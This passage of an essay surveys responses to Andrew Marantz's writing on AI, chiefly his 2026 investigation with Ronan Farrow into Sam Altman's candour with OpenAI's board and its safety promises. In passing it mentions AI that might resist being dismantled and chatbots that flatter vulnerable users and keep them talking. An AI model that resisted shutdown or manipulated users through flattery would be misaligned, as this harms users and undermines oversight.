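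Others sided with Turkel. On the same day as Futrelle, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that the choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Two days later, Richard Seymour went further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He thinks that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their work is "maximally important" and deserves unprecedented investment. That may well describe some executives, but it fits Yudkowsky badly, since he wants governments to stop the companies from building the product at all.

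### What people will do with AI

The blogger behind Lasken's Log found Marantz's article informative but biased. In *New Yorker article on AI debate*, the blogger complains that the article concentrates on what AI will do and neglects what people will do with it, and compares this to discussing a child's development without mentioning the parents.

The blogger's main example is the atomic bomb. Most of the physicists who explored the structure of the atom early in the twentieth century were not thinking of weapons, and Einstein said the possibility had never occurred to him. After rumours spread that Hitler's government was working on a bomb, the leading physicists supported an American one. The blogger blames the deaths that followed on the people who studied the atom, not on the atom itself, and argues that AI will likewise have no moral code except what people program into it. It will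 create an advanced medical system or wipe out part of humanity if its designers want it to.

The history is a little too neat. Lise Meitner, who helped discover nuclear fission, refused to work on the bomb, and Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 once it was clear that Germany would not have one. But most of his colleagues stayed after the original reason for the project had gone, which supports the blogger's view that human choices mattered more than the physics.

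The comparison works for deliberate misuse, such as a government ordering an AI to design a weapon. It works less well for the danger that worries Yudkowsky, because a bomb has no goals and doesn't resist being dismantled. The blogger assumes that an AI will do what its designers want, but alignment researchers doubt this. He or she ends the post by urging people to tell AI to sustain humanity and the Earth, but nobody yet knows how to make sure that a machine more capable than people would carry out that instruction as they meant it.

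The article does give some attention to human decisions, since the blogger quotes Marantz on people who advise governments and companies. The bomb's history suggests how the two dangers could combine. The physicists hurried because they feared that a rival would build it first. A government or company with the same fear about AI could deploy a system before anyone knew how to control it, even if nobody involved wanted to do harm.

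## What has Marantz reported about AI since?

Marantz's next known article on AI was an investigation of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He wrote "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" with Ronan Farrow, an investigative reporter, and The New Yorker published it on 6 April 2026. Shorter AI articles by him may well exist from the two years between the two articles.

The investigation runs to about 16,000 words and centres on Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. Farrow and Marantz wanted to know what the board meant when it complained about his candour. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* quotes a thread by Farrow, who had been investigating for a year and a half and counted more than 100 interviews. David Remnick, the magazine's editor, interviewed the pair for WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues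 at OpenAI*. He said they had spoken to Altman six times, and Farrow said it was more than a dozen by the end of the fact-checking.

Much of the evidence comes from two sets of private documents. In autumn 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, compiled about 70 pages of memos on Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, using Slack messages and personnel records. Dario Amodei kept notes while he was a senior figure at OpenAI, which he left in 2020 to co-found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some directors took the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted with the future of humanity.

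Both men now run companies that compete with OpenAI, which gives them a reason to want Altman to look bad. But they wrote these documents while they still worked at OpenAI, so commercial rivalry can't explain their contents, though personal dislike might.

### What Altman allegedly kept from the board

According to Farrow's thread, Altman told the board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved certain features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork and allegedly found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones.

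Another director, Tasha McCauley, is said to have learned of a different omission by chance. *OpenAI #16*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that quotes the article at length, describes how an employee pulled her aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review. Altman had briefed the board for many hours, allegedly without mentioning it.

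The directors also didn't know that Altman had privately agreed with Brockman and Sutskever that he would become chief executive and would resign if they both thought it necessary. All three men confirm that the agreement existed, but Altman disputes the article's description of it as a deal for the job and says he took the post only because he was asked to. Brockman says the promise was informal, "purely altruistic" and Altman's own idea. Even on Brockman's account, though, Altman had given two colleagues a way to remove him without telling the board, which was responsible for that decision.

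One allegation concerns the company's records. When OpenAI was turning itself from a pure nonprofit into a company with capped profits, a director named Holden Karnofsky objected that the change undervalued the nonprofit. Notes from the time say he voted against it. A lawyer for the board then warned that his dissent might prompt someone to investigate, and the minutes record an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI answers that several employees remember him abstaining, and it gave the reporters the minutes. The employees' memories count for something, but the minutes don't, because the allegation is that they are wrong. (Karnofsky is Amodei's brother-in-law, so he is not a neutral witness either.)

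Outsiders cannot resolve some of the contradictions. After Altman's return, the new board commissioned an inquiry but published no report. Altman said he believed that every director who joined afterwards had heard the findings in an oral briefing. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie".

### What happened to the safety promises

Amodei's notes describe a dispute over Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI. OpenAI's charter said that in some circumstances the company would stop competing with another project close to building AGI and help it instead. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this commitment at the top, and Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. By Amodei's account, he read the provision aloud to Altman, who still denied that it existed until another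 colleague confirmed it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

In 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment team" to work on aligning machines more capable than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had "secured to date". Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it got between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's computing power. A researcher added that most of this was on the oldest machines. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who allegedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024.

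The team probably got less than OpenAI had promised, though the two percentages may not measure the same thing. The promise was a share of what OpenAI had in 2023, while the 1 to 2 per cent seems to be a share of what it had when the team was working. Even 2 per cent would have met the promise only if the total had grown at least tenfold in between, which is unlikely because the team lasted about a year. Murati's alleged answer also makes sense only if the team was getting less than promised.

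An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that the company still has an alignment team, that he is on it, and that it is one of the largest and best-equipped research programmes there. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI does useful alignment work, but doubts that it would be enough for a superintelligence. The reply gives context to an exchange in the article, in which the reporters asked to interview researchers working on "existential safety" and an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." Mowshowitz points out that the phrase is not a standard term. The representative may have been unaware of the work, or only unfamiliar with the term.

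One allegation is that OpenAI's leaders discussed getting rival governments, including those of China and Russia, to bid for its technology, a proposal known inside the company as the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described Brockman's aim as "a prisoner's dilemma", in which every country would have to pay because it would be dangerous to be the one that hadn't. Executives raised the idea with at least one potential donor and dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was not serious, and OpenAI calls it one of many ideas it considered. Marantz told Remnick that the company defended itself partly by saying it had talked about giving the technology away, not selling it.

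### How strong the case is

Farrow and Marantz say that neither set of documents contains a "smoking gun" and that the case rests on a pattern of incidents that mostly look minor on their own. As a very minor example, Farrow told Remnick that Altman had apparently told colleagues he was a champion table-tennis player, but turned out to be among the worst in the office. Altman says he was probably joking.

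The article says that Amodei and Sutskever were never close friends and came to similar conclusions, which makes their agreement more telling. But people who have fallen out with the same man tend to talk to each other, and some will reinterpret old misunderstandings as lies. The reporters did discard claims they couldn't support. Farrow said that Altman's rivals were spreading serious allegations about his private life, and that he and Marantz had found no evidence for them after months of checking.

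Most of the published reactions were favourable. The technology writer John Gruber called the article "meticulously researched and sourced" in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), and credited Altman for cooperating. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus said he thought the article greatly strengthened his long-standing argument that Altman should not be trusted, and asked whether someone outside the company should review Altman's decisions. Mowshowitz, who also distrusts Altman, found the article mostly fair but thought it belonged to the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism, and would have cut some of it. The investor Paul Graham disputed its account of how Altman left Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run. Robert Wright's NonZero Newsletter pointed out that many of the people who called Altman duplicitous were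 anonymous.

Early on 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It bounced off and hurt nobody. That afternoon he replied publicly to the article in a blog post, which TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes at length. He called the article "incendiary" and wrote that he had brushed aside a warning that it made things more dangerous for him. He said he was "not proud of being conflict-averse", or of how he had handled himself with the former board, and he apologised to people he had hurt. This general admission does not address the particular allegations about the safety panel and the computing power.

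The suggested link between the article and the attack is weak. Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026) cites a report that the suspect, a 20-year-old man, had recently written that AI would "lead to human extinction". According to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), the campaign group PauseAI said he had joined its online forum about two years earlier. He had posted about 34 messages there, none explicitly calling for violence. His interest in the subject therefore long predated the article about Altman's honesty. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* also objected to Altman's plea to "de-escalate the rhetoric", on the grounds that he and other AI executives had themselves spent a decade talking about AI in existential terms.

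### What Marantz says about AI

Marantz gives his own opinions more freely in interviews than he did, by most accounts, in his article on the doomers. Paraphrasing a 2015 blog post by Altman, he told Remnick that a superintelligence could kill people by accident, without "coming alive" like the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He added that nobody has to believe in "sci-fi existential harms" to see the damage chatbots already do, such as worsening some people's psychosis by flattering them and keeping them talking. Dan Turkel had complained that the 2024 article ignored present harms, and here Marantz gives them equal weight. He also thinks that even the harshest critics have to admit the technology is useful and fun, and that it would threaten fewer jobs if it weren't.

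Marantz is mainly interested in why Altman used to ask for regulation. Around 2015 the public was tired of boastful technology executives, and Altman's message was that his product was so frightening that the government ought to regulate him. Marantz calls this "a counterintuitively very good sales pitch". It worked especially well on researchers, because some of the people most able to build advanced AI were also the most afraid of it. Altman could tell them that he was just as scared, and that OpenAI would be the good guys and Google the villain. Under President Biden, Altman visited the White House often and urged officials to regulate more heavily. Marantz contrasts this with the first day of Donald Trump's second term, when the new administration announced huge data-centre projects and began to endorse faster AI development.

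Altman's blog posts also changed, from warning that a rogue AI could wipe out humanity to promising cures for cancer. Marantz concluded that "either you were lying then or you're lying now". Remnick suggested that new research might have made Altman less alarmed. "He might, but he didn't," Marantz answered, meaning that Altman had not offered that explanation and had instead redefined the alignment problem as an annoyance, like an Instagram feed that wastes people's time.

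Farrow was gentler. He said Altman explains the change, "not totally unfairly", as an adaptation to new circumstances. He thought Altman was not a villain and often believes what he is saying when he says it. Marantz said he agreed, which is hard to reconcile with his own verdict, since a man who sincerely believes two opposite things at different times is unreliable but isn't lying. The difference may not matter much to a board deciding whether to rely on Altman.

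Marantz says more about why the present contenders for control of AI worry him than about who should control it. He thinks the heads of the leading companies believe they are competing for an "AGI dictatorship", or for the ring in Tolkien's novels, and so feel that anything is worth doing to win. His example is from February 2026, when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic because the company would not let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Altman said publicly that he stood with Anthropic while privately negotiating for the same contract.

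He also objects to the location of a data centre that OpenAI plans to build in the United Arab Emirates. He says it will be seven times the size of Central Park and use about as much electricity as Miami. Marantz distinguishes between raising money for a film in the Gulf, where many industries find funding, and putting what may become a superintelligence there. Farrow said critics fear that a dictator could end up with a disproportionate share of the most powerful technology on Earth. Neither of them suggested to Remnick a body that should be in charge instead.

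Other interviewers pressed them on that. On Lawfare's podcast, the law professor Kate Klonick asked whether any of the legal problems the article raises, including possible fraud, could stop OpenAI or change its course before it sold shares to the public. *Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz on Sam Altman’s Trust Problem*, an episode of Channels with Peter Kafka, discussed whether the trouble is "structural, not just personal" and, if so, what oversight there should be.

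### How it differs from the 2024 article

"Among the A.I. Doomsayers" relies on scenes Marantz observed in person rather than on leaked memos. In the house scene with the lawn chair, which tess.oconnor.cx (2024) quotes, a guest named Grace talks in the kitchen with a neuroscientist who has spent years trying to build a digital copy of the human brain. They discuss whether written English needs more punctuation marks. Two people named Daniel argue about AI testing, and one of them is a coder who had left OpenAI for a safety nonprofit.

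The investigation of Altman examines whether he told particular people the truth, a question that documents can help to answer. Former employees like that coder, who were characters in the 2024 article, are now the kind of people whose testimony matters, and Altman gets to dispute it line by line. Paul Crowley's complaint that Marantz prefers people to ideas has much less force here, because the investigation is about Altman's character.

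How much Altman's character matters still depends on what people believe about AI. Farrow described some critics who think AI may kill everyone and therefore find Altman's alleged dishonesty terrifying, and others who see only a badly managed company. The two groups could agree on every incident in the article and still disagree about whether people outside OpenAI should care.
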